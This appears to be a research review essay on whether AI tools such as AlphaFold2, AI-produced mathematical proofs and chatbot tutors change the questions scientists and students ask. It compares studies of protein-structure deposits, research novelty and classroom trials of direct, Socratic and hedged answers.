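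Biologists kept doing experiments to determine protein structures after AlphaFold2's release, even though its predictions could have made those experiments pointless. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no slowdown after the release. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after July 2021, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't shift toward proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. Hill and Stein caution that some may have continued because they were trained to do experiments, even where a prediction would have been enough.

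Many biologists used AlphaFold's predictions as a tool. X-ray data are much easier to interpret when a biologist can start from the structure of a similar protein, and before 2021 someone had to have already solved that structure. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the starting structures biologists reported for proteins with no similar solved structure, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

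Mohnen and Gans measured the share of amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently in each of 530,495 proteins, which averages 87%, and checked whether proteins with a higher share gained more deposits after 2021. They estimate that deposits for a fully covered protein rose 41% relative to those for a protein with no coverage. Among proteins that already had a structure, the gain in follow-up deposits was 64%. Few proteins have almost no coverage, so the gaps between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters, 14% and 21% respectively, are more realistic.

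The total number of structures can hold steady while well-predicted proteins gain 41% relative to poorly predicted ones. Suppose laboratories deposit 50 structures of well-predicted proteins and 50 of poorly predicted ones each year. If they switch to 58 and 42, the total is still 100, but well-predicted proteins have gained 38% relative to the others.

The 41% figure depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw counts, total deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts least well. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to better electron microscopes, which made large proteins and proteins in cell membranes easier to study, and they adjust for it. The rise in follow-ups is more certain because it also appears in the raw counts.

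Some of the follow-ups went beyond repeating earlier work. Deposits showing a protein in a new shape rose by 41%, and those showing it with a biologically meaningful molecule attached rose by 22%. Biologists who could look up a protein's usual shape went on to ask what shape it takes when something binds to it. This increase in depth fits Kelly's expectation that answers lead to further questions.

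### More research on unsolved proteins

Many more biologists use protein structures than solve them. Hill and Stein compared papers about proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with papers about proteins that didn't, excluding papers that mainly reported structures. Their sample was a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, of which about 7% had an experimental structure. After AlphaFold2's release, research on the proteins without an experimental structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the others.

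Solved proteins had about ten times as many papers each as unsolved ones, but unsolved proteins were so much more numerous that they accounted for about 57% of the papers. One of Hill and Stein's estimates, a 23% rise in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones, would take that share to about 62%. The shift had begun slowly before 2021, so Hill and Stein had to adjust for the earlier trend.

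Hill and Stein describe a case from the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory. The team knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to a sperm protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. The team guessed that it joined two others to form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea. The predictions led the team from its original question to a new, more specific one that it could test.

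Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found that biologists turned towards less familiar proteins, using different data and different comparison groups. They used an LLM to pick out 248,191 papers that drew on structural knowledge. The share of these papers dealing with genes that had no experimental structure had been falling before 2021, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Compared with papers that mentioned genes but did not use structures, the gain was 5.2 points.

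Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. Their estimates are imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. But a delay is plausible, because knowing a protein's shape doesn't help much with drugs until somebody knows what the protein does in a disease, and for many unsolved proteins nobody does. A ready answer to one question may not change what people ask next if they still need the answer to another.

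### Whether biologists reached new territory

The studies disagree about the structures themselves. Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures of unsolved proteins. In a typical year before AlphaFold2, about 20 in every 10,000 unsolved proteins got a first structure. They estimate that full coverage cut this by 31%, to about 14, but their own check suggests part of the fall had begun earlier. The first structures biologists did produce were more often of proteins similar to solved ones. First structures for an entire protein family fell by 49%, and structures with a fold new to the archive fell by 62%.

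Sun and colleagues sorted 245,396 archive entries into research projects and measured the share of each project's structures that were novel. This share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold2 and then levelled off. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend, equal to roughly three and a half years of the earlier decline. So biologists stopped becoming less adventurous, but they were no more adventurous than they had been in 2021.

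| Study | What the researchers counted | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All new structures | The field before and after 2021 | No change |
| Hill and Stein | Papers about proteins, without structure papers | Unsolved with solved proteins | Up 15–40% for unsolved ones |
| Mohnen and Gans | Deposits per protein | Well-predicted with poorly predicted proteins | Follow-ups up, first structures not up, new families and folds down |
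| Sun and colleagues | Share of novel structures per project | The field with its own earlier trend | Long decline stopped |

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of novelty. Sun and colleagues count a structure as novel if no earlier one came from the same group of proteins, where a group shares at least 70% of its sequence. Mohnen and Gans use 50% for their protein families. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one would probably count as novel for Sun and colleagues, but as filling in a known family for Mohnen and Gans. If AlphaFold2 drew biologists towards proteins like this one, novelty would stay steady under Sun and colleagues' definition and fall under Mohnen and Gans's.

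Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, so they may credit AlphaFold2 with changes that had other causes, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins within the same years, which removes changes that affected the whole field. But if AlphaFold2 made biologists bolder about every protein, their method would miss that effect.

Sun and colleagues also find that papers citing AlphaFold studied 38% more novel proteins than other papers of the same period. This is weak evidence, because biologists studying an unfamiliar protein have the most need of a prediction and might have studied it anyway. Their finding that the decline in novelty stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well is stronger evidence, but it conflicts with Mohnen and Gans, who find that first structures did worst among those same proteins. Both teams used the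 same public archive, so applying each team's definition of novelty in the other's comparison would show whether the definition or the comparison matters more.

### Easier to solve or less worth solving

Researchers disagree about how a prediction affects an experiment. Sun and colleagues argue that an AI tool's effect depends on where it raises the chance of success most. Suppose solving a familiar protein is worth 10 to a researcher and has a 60% chance of success, while solving an unfamiliar one is worth 20 and has a 20% chance. If both cost the same to study, the familiar protein is the better choice, with an expected value of 6 against 4. A tool that raises the chances to 90% and 20% widens the gap to 9 against 4. One that raises them to 66% and 40% reverses it, to 6.6 against 8. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold2 is the second kind of tool, because it predicts many protein structures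 well even when nobody has solved a similar one.

Mohnen and Gans agree that a prediction improves the odds of solving a protein, but they note that an experiment is worth less when a good prediction already exists. In the example, if the prediction cuts the value of solving the unfamiliar protein from 20 to 12, the expected value of trying is only 4.8 even at the improved odds of 40%, and the researcher stays with the familiar protein. The choice depends on how much value a first experimental structure keeps once a prediction exists.

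If Mohnen and Gans are right, the loss may fall mostly on later AI systems, which learn from experimental structures. Suppose a follow-up is worth 6 to a laboratory now and 1 to future systems, and a first structure from a remote family is worth 4 now and 5 later. A laboratory that captures only a fifth of the later value would value the follow-up at 6.2 and the remote structure at 5, so it would do the follow-up. Counting all the later value, the remote structure is worth more, 9 compared with 7. Like Carnehl and Schneider's case for funding moonshots, this is an argument for paying someone to choose the remote question. Mohnen and Gans don't claim that biologists are worse off overall, because new AI systems also need the kinds of data that follow-ups supply.

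### AI across the natural sciences

AlphaFold2 answers one question in one field. The study by Hao and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, covers all kinds of AI used in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology since 1980. They trained a language model to identify papers that use AI by their titles and abstracts, starting with examples from eight AI journals and conferences. Checked against samples labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 on a measure that penalises both missed AI papers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

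Hardly any of this is evidence about chatbots, because Hao and colleagues mostly studied scientists who use AI to analyse data, not to ask for answers. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that find patterns in images. LLMs are among the 15 most common methods, but the data end in early 2025. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss uses of AI that papers don't mention, and somebody who got the idea for a paper from ChatGPT would rarely say so in the abstract.

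Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Some of this is probably selection, because Hao and colleagues, at least in their career analysis, count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and prolific people have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of qualifying and one with 5 papers a 5% chance, so AI scientists would have more papers even if AI made no difference. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have established cause and effect.

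Scientists who adopt AI may already differ from those who don't, which can bias any study that compares the two groups. Sun and colleagues say this applies to several recent studies, including Kusumegi and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). Sun and colleagues' own study avoids this problem by following a whole field, but its results also reflect everything else that happened to the field.

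### What the 4.63% measures

Hao and colleagues also report that AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. In equal-sized samples, AI papers typically covered a smaller area of the embedding space than other papers. The pattern held in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

This shows that AI papers are more alike than other papers, but not that science has narrowed. Fewer than one in a hundred papers are AI papers, and science as a whole loses range only if they replace papers that would have covered more varied subjects. Some of the similarity may also come from wording, because the measure uses titles and abstracts. Two abstracts that both describe training a neural network will probably be rated more alike than their subjects are. Papers that all used the same microscope might look narrow for the same reason.

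Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI more on topics with more available data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no bearing on how much they used it. This fits the streetlight effect, in which researchers concentrate on the options that data make visible. It also helps explain how AI could narrow science in general while AlphaFold2 widened some of biology. Most AI tools are useful only for questions on which scientists already have plenty of data, but AlphaFold2 gave biologists information about proteins they had hardly studied.

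The study's other main finding concerns what happens after a paper appears. Hao and colleagues took all the papers that cite the same earlier paper and counted how often they cite one another:

engagement = actual citations among them / possible citations among them

Engagement is the share of possible citations among papers citing the same original that were actually made. If 10 papers cite the same original, there are 45 possible citations among them, so 9 actual citations would be 20% engagement. Papers that build on AI research had 22% less engagement, which in this example means about 7 citations instead of 9. Hao and colleagues conclude that researchers gather around popular AI papers without building on each other's work.

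They take this, together with the narrower range of topics, as a sign that AI pushes scientists towards solving known problems and away from finding new ones. But they also found that, by one measure, the papers citing an AI paper were 3.46% more varied than those citing other papers. Low engagement could mean that many scientists are unknowingly repeating each other's work, or that they are studying different questions and have little reason to cite one another. Telling these apart would require reading the papers to see which questions they address.

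### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have a more direct reason to worry about ready answers, because a proof settles the question it answers. During 2026, AI systems began to solve major open problems. In September, *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) described the solution of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. About a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a joint declaration, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Tao, one of the 25, published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,000 people had signed it a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

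The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems and may help mathematicians understand more, but they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their account, a famous problem was useful because a solution reliably meant that somebody had found new methods, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. Companies now often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing the earlier work behind them. Supervisors also choose problems for students mainly to develop the students' skills. The signatories say that years of this training develop "the ability to formulate new questions and ideas", and that this purpose is at risk when AI produces the result directly.

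A childhood story shows how working on a question can produce others. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two cubes can't add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. Gowers wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

| Step | Numbers |
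|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

The attempt failed, but Gowers noticed that the second differences go up in equal steps. He then asked what happens with other powers and found that taking differences of *n*th powers repeatedly always ends in a row of the same number, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). A child who asked a chatbot about Fermat's Last Theorem today would learn at once that mathematicians had proved it, and might never write out the cubes. The child might also ask how the proof works, which Gowers could not, because nobody had proved the theorem yet.

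Others are less worried. In a response published in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, too many for one person to absorb, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they interpret those. Gans, who co-wrote one of the AlphaFold2 studies, compares the declaration to the loss of library browsing, in which people went to a shelf for one book and found a more interesting one beside it. Evans made a similar point about online journals.

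Whether easy access to AI proofs has changed the questions mathematicians ask is still a matter of opinion. The closest thing to an observation is a complaint by Um Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, quoted in 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Um objects to people who give an LLM a large number of problems at once and write up the few it solves. In that kind of research, the LLM's abilities determine which questions get answered, much as Gans's model predicts for AI of moderate ability. Um gives no figures, and neither does Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University, who worries in the same report that mathematicians will end up working only in the directions an LLM suggests.

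If proofs became easy to get, new kinds of question could also become worth asking. A mathematician who can test 500 variations of a conjecture in an afternoon might look for a pattern in which ones hold, as Gowers did with differences. Much would depend on whether the proofs contain something mathematicians can reuse. AlphaFold2's answers led to more questions partly because biologists could use a predicted shape in the next experiment. A proof that introduces a method can be useful in the same way, more so than a verdict of true or false alone.

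Researchers could look for such a change in the open questions and conjectures in mathematics papers. They would compare branches where AI proves theorems well with branches where it still struggles, before and after 2026. Mathematicians would have to judge which questions they want answered, without knowing when each was published. Counting the questions wouldn't be enough, because an LLM can add ten routine ones to any paper.

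## Trials of direct answers, Socratic questions and stated uncertainty

The developers of an assistant decide how much of an answer it gives and in what form, so they may also influence what people ask next. An assistant can answer outright. It can use Socratic prompting, which means replying with questions or hints that lead people to work out the answer themselves. It can also state its uncertainty, by including in the answer how sure it is, what experts dispute and what nobody knows yet. Each style might handle the question "Why do maple leaves turn red in autumn?" like this:

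| Style | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The leaf breaks down its green pigment, chlorophyll, and makes a red one, anthocyanin. |
| Socratic prompting | The leaf breaks down its green pigment in autumn. What would you see if it had other pigments underneath? How could you check whether the red one was there all summer? |
| Stated uncertainty | The leaf breaks down its green pigment and makes a red one, anthocyanin. Biologists are sure of that, but they disagree about why a tree would put a new pigment in a leaf it is about to drop. It may shield the leaf from sunlight while the tree recovers nutrients, or it may warn off insects. |

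The direct answer is the quickest to read, but it seems complete, and preschoolers explored a toy less after a lesson that seemed complete. The Socratic reply gives the reader something to work out, which is welcome in a biology lesson but annoying during a crossword. The reply that states uncertainty exposes a gap in knowledge, so information gap theory predicts that it should prompt more questions, such as whether insects really avoid red leaves.

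Most experiments have compared only direct answers and Socratic questions, usually in mathematics lessons. The researchers mainly studied what students learned, but some also kept the messages students typed.

### A plain tutor and a guarded one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

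During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students. Practice scores were therefore a very poor measure of what students had learned.

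According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor asked for help and tried to solve the problems. Both groups were practising the same kind of mathematics, so the difference suggests that students adapt their questions to what a tool will give them.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. PsyPost reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the teachers' input. A version that gave correct, fully explained answers might have done less harm than GPT Base, or none.

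Other experiments suggest that direct explanations can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on problems in four areas of mathematics. Those given worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam with rewards for doing well. Some students also had restricted or unrestricted access to an AI tutor based on GPT-4. The students with the tutor learned more without reading less, and according to 190 Research Blog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, unrestricted access in particular improved learning.

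The task may explain part of the difference. Bastani and colleagues' students were solving problems, which GPT Base could do for them, or appear to do. The university students were trying to understand a text, and a chatbot's explanation of a chapter doesn't complete that task for them.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gap between assisted and unassisted work among students learning to write mathematical proofs. Researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get an AI support system early and 78 to get it later. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

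### Guided lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Socratic prompting with 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 classes used Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot, in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Students using Guided Learning worked in pairs, with one typing while the other took notes and helped with the thinking. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question, and 2% gave a solution.

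Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, which would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who started with better mathematics scores gained more.

Google recorded 7,421 conversations and used an AI model to sort them by what the students seemed to want. In the first week, 25.1% of the exchanges were in conversations aimed at getting a solution, and 67.7% were in conversations aimed at building a skill. In the last week, the shares were 6.3% and 91.7%. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, a summary from Google DeepMind, Ghahramani (2026) gives 10% for solutions in the last week instead of 6.3%, and takes the change as proof that students "wanted to understand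 how they got there".

A simpler explanation is that students stopped asking for solutions because Gemini hardly ever gave one. Teachers also wrote the students' first prompts and put the beginnings of further questions on the blackboard, so the records measure how well a class followed a lesson plan, not what the students were curious about. The share of conversations aimed at getting information also fell, from 5.6% to 1.2%. That isn't necessarily bad in a lesson about fractions, but it doesn't suggest that guided questions lead students to ask about more things.

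The trial also can't show that Socratic prompting is better than direct answers, since no class used Gemini without Guided Learning. The gain may have come partly from the structured lessons, pair work or the novelty of tablets. Google describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

### An optional tutor in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years to practise on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an optional AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. Other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software that had no chatbot.

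The grades assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low note that this is about what earlier research would predict from the same practice without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organisation, instead emphasises the estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. That figure fairly summarises what the whole package can do, but it does not show that the tutor contributed anything.

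Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, and 96% sent it at least one message. But the typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that students sent in the second year:

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question, with no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
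| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | A button asking for help to check an answer |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off the subject | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The short answers are hard to interpret because a student who types "6 x 8" may be making as little effort as possible or doing exactly what the tutor asked. A Socratic tutor asks the questions, so the student's messages will be mostly answers, and counting the student's questions will make that student look less curious than one who uses an ordinary chatbot.

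### Two results from universities

At a selective university in Chile, a researcher built an AI assistant for an econometrics course and ran two randomized experiments. In the first, the researcher encouraged students to use the assistant before the midterm. They reported using it more, but their midterm results did not improve. In the second, students received advice before the final exam on how to use the assistant to learn. They began to treat it more like a tutor, and their exam results improved. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed their own AI tools for their classes.

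The 19-university trial measured learning mostly with supervised exams on paper, where students couldn't use AI, so copied work doesn't explain the gain. In Chile, encouraging students to use the assistant barely improved their results until they also got advice on how to use it, so the way students use a tool may matter as much as whether it gives answers. But exam scores don't measure whether students asked different questions.

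### Why students ignore a tutor that withholds answers

A student who only wants to finish an exercise gets little from a tutor like Khanmigo. If the student gets a multiple-choice problem wrong and three options remain, trying them one by one takes two more attempts on average, or perhaps 20 seconds. Talking to the tutor may take two minutes, and the student still has to find the answer. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase one student who told the tutor to just give the answer, because the student had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it.

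Oreopoulos and Low mostly blame a lack of initiative, since struggling students are the least likely to ask for help. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a student who wanted to use it well, but that "most students don't use it that way." Some students may also not know what to ask, because asking a good question about a mistake requires some idea of what went wrong. The inconvenience of opening the chat window doesn't seem to be the reason, since students sent no more messages after Khan Academy made the window open by itself in January 2026.

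Withholding answers isn't enough on its own to make students ignore a tutor, either. Gemini hardly ever gave solutions in Sierra Leone, yet 69% of the students there used it for the requested 12 hours or more. The difference is that their teachers had built it into the lesson. Like Khanmigo, other tutoring programs have had little use when students decided whether to use them. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected them to complete two 30-minute sessions.

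Neither study of an optional tutor like Khanmigo gave some students a version that answered directly, so it is unclear how much of the low use came from withheld answers. Students in Turkey readily used GPT Base once they could get answers from it, which suggests that withholding answers may have played a part. But that kind of use did not help them on the exam, so more messages would not necessarily have been an improvement in Tennessee.

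Making the tutor part of the exercise may work better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), students had to get three problems in a row right before moving on. This rule alone did not improve their scores on a later test. Combining it with an AI tutor produced the most encouraging scores, but the gain was only marginally significant and was concentrated in the material from the first exercise. Students can't get three in a row right by guessing, so they have more reason to pay attention to a hint.

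### Questions from the assistant

Outside lessons, chatbots also ask people questions, but usually to get on with the task. In *What Makes a Question Curious*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the chatbots' questions in four public collections of conversations. They classed questions such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?" as ordinary. They classed questions such as "What assumptions are you making?" and "What else might explain this?" as curiosity-oriented, because these invite the person to look for evidence, reasons or alternatives. Only 17% to 28% of the questions were curiosity-oriented, depending on the collection.

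Borah and colleagues then compared the messages people typed after curiosity-oriented questions with those they typed after ordinary ones, using pairs of questions with similar models, topics and preceding conversation. In the three collections where an AI model wrote the replies, people's next messages were 3 to 11 words longer after the curiosity-oriented questions. A language model judge also labelled these messages curious more often, by 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points.

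This is an association, like the link between varied answers and varied next questions in the ChatGPT logs. Someone who is already exploring a subject may draw more exploratory questions from the chatbot and would have kept exploring anyway. The comparison also favours curiosity-oriented questions, because the natural reply to "Would you like me to continue?" is "yes". Borah and colleagues compared only kinds of questions, so they can't tell whether a question prompts more curiosity than a plain answer does.

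Curiosity-oriented questions didn't consistently make people more likely to ask a question of their own. The share who did rose by 2.0 points in one collection and fell by 3.5 and 1.8 points in two others, though the 1.8-point fall could be due to chance. This makes sense, since people often respond to a question by answering it. The effect on curiosity also didn't clearly last. When Borah and colleagues followed conversations for five more turns, people who had received a curiosity-oriented question were less curious than the others for the first three turns and 1.4 points more curious on the fifth. They call this late rise encouraging, but they had only 1,861 judged turns across two groups and five positions, an average of fewer than 200 per group at each position, so a difference of 1.4 points means very little. The lower curiosity in the first three turns also conflicts with their finding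 about the next message, and they don't resolve this.

They also showed 50 people some real requests, each with a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would keep them thinking. They were more open to questions when they wanted advice or were framing a creative or research project, and less open when they wanted an explanation. Participants clearly judged 18 of the 93 curiosity-oriented questions useful and 39 not useful, with no clear judgment on the other 36. A chatbot that always asked such questions would therefore annoy people more often than it helped them.

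Assistants can also help people ask their own questions. In *GPT-3-Driven Pedagogical Agents to Train Children's Curious Question-Asking Skills* (Abdelghani et al., 2023), 75 children aged nine and ten practised asking questions with the help of cues. Closed cues led to one particular question, while open cues left several possible. The closed cues worked about equally well whether people or GPT-3, an early LLM, had written them. Children who got the open cues did better.

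This is one of the few experiments here designed to improve people's questions. But the children were doing an exercise in asking questions, so they knew they were expected to ask them. The experiment doesn't show whether they asked more at home.

### Hedged answers and visible sources

Kidd and Birhane predicted that people stop looking for information after a confident answer. If so, a statement of doubt should keep them looking. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested part of this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. Phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Readers may find these phrases easier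 to pass over, perhaps because they cast doubt on the subject rather than the answerer.

Kim and other colleagues ran a second experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They found that adding an explanation to an answer made people rely on the answer more, whether or not it was right. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. So people do notice signs that an answer may be wrong, but a fluent explanation may hide them.

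Hedging helps most when it is selective. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a person has time to check 30. Checking 30 at random will find about 6 of the errors. If the assistant hedges on 30 answers that include 15 of the errors, checking those 30 will find 15. If it hedges on all 100, the person has to pick at random again and will probably learn to ignore the hedges.

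Another way to keep people looking is to put other sources beside the answer. In *The Effects of Goal-setting on Learning during Information Seeking with Generative AI* (Urgo, Li and colleagues, 2026), 120 people were asked to learn about diffusion and osmosis with a chatbot. Half also had a tab listing ten web pages related to their latest request. Of these 60 people, 26 said they used the tab to check the chatbot's information, and 27 said they used it to find something the chatbot hadn't covered. Among people who took notes in a plain text editor, those with the tab rated the chatbot's information lower than those without it, perhaps because they could compare it with the web pages.

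The tab made little difference to what people asked. Urgo and colleagues sorted all 1,139 requests into types, and the only significant change was that people with the tab made fewer requests about format, such as asking for a single paragraph. Many of them also wrongly believed that the chatbot had taken its information from the listed pages. Someone who believes this will give too little weight to agreement between the chatbot and the pages, or be more puzzled by disagreement than they should be.

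A different tool did change people's questions. Half of the participants had a panel in which they wrote at least three goals before they started and then took notes under each goal. They asked for more examples and comparisons between concepts than the other participants did, and less often asked the chatbot what else they should learn. They also pasted less text into their notes and had learned more by the end of the session, but did no better on a test a week later. Writing the goals took about five minutes. Everyone used the same chatbot, which answered whatever they asked, so people's questions can be changed without withholding anything.

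### Whether AI can prompt new questions

The historian Dan Cohen thinks that today's chatbots are badly suited to prompting new questions, because people prompt them and they answer (*Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions*, 2026). His example is "How long is the coast of Britain?", the title of a 1967 paper by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. It sounds like a question for a search engine, but Mandelbrot noticed that the answer depends on the length of the ruler. A shorter ruler follows more of the small inlets, so the measured length keeps growing as the ruler shrinks. This led to fractal geometry, the study of shapes that look similar at every scale. Cohen doubts that a model trained on everything published before Mandelbrot's paper would have been curious about the coast.

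Nobody has tested that claim, but Cohen's proposals don't depend on it. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that new scientific questions come from repeated encounters with anomalies, facts that don't fit what people think they know. Cohen suggests that a library's search tool could show a few items that an ordinary search would miss, or read everything on a subject and report what nobody has studied.

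The coast shows how stated uncertainty might do the same thing. A direct answer gives one length in kilometres, which satisfies the reader. A reply that gave the different lengths published in two reference works, and said both were measured carefully, would show Mandelbrot's anomaly to anyone who asked. Most people would still just pick a number. But a chatbot answers so many people that even if only a very small share wondered about the discrepancy, they could ask a lot of new questions.

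If one tool gives every researcher in a field the same list of unstudied questions, they may all choose the first one, just as the five researchers all chose the project they could see. Giving different researchers different questions would avoid this.

### Whether withholding an answer is paternalistic

An adult who asks why leaves turn red and gets a question in return may reasonably feel patronised. People know better than a developer whether they have time for a lesson. They might be writing a speech, settling an argument or asking on behalf of a bored child. A direct answer also leaves them free to spend their effort on another subject, as Kelly's side expects.

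The usual defence of Socratic prompting is that what people want in the moment can conflict with their own goals. The Turkish students wanted the answers to their practice problems, but presumably also wanted to pass the exam. Borah and colleagues also cite earlier research in which learners preferred methods that felt effective but taught them less.

This defence is strongest when people have chosen to learn something, such as by joining a course or switching on a study mode, because withholding the answer helps them stick to that choice when they get tired. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because the developer would be guessing at a goal the person never mentioned. Stated uncertainty mostly avoids the objection, since it adds information and takes little time to read. But a developer could hedge everything to avoid blame, which would leave people with less help and no better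 idea of what to check.

Developers' published policies broadly follow this line between study tools and general assistants. Ghahramani writes that Google tuned Guided Learning, a feature students or teachers choose to use, to put understanding ahead of direct answers. Khan Academy built Khanmigo to coach students in the same way, and in 2026 it redesigned its site so that the tutor starts automatically during practice.

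OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave in general use. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the Spec now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and transparency, and human agency. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and the models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what a person values.

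That favours answering the question. But "ordinarily" leaves room for cases where an instruction conflicts with a person's wider aims, such as when a student asks a chatbot for help preparing for an exam and then asks for all the solutions. Supporting human agency can also mean either respecting people's choice to get a quick answer or helping them stay able to work things out without the assistant. An assistant could do both by mentioning that it can give hints instead and letting the person decide.

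### Which style suits which purpose

The evidence favours giving a direct answer to someone who needs a fact or a finished task. People prefer direct answers, and no trial found that such answers harmed people who didn't later need to do the work alone.

When people have to learn a skill, it matters most that they still do part of the work. Hints achieved this in Turkey, where they avoided the harm of GPT Base, but students who got them did no better on the exam than students without AI. Worked solutions and explanations can also teach people who study them instead of copying them. Having a teacher or an exercise that makes people use the tutor probably matters more than the tutor's exact style, as the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee suggests.

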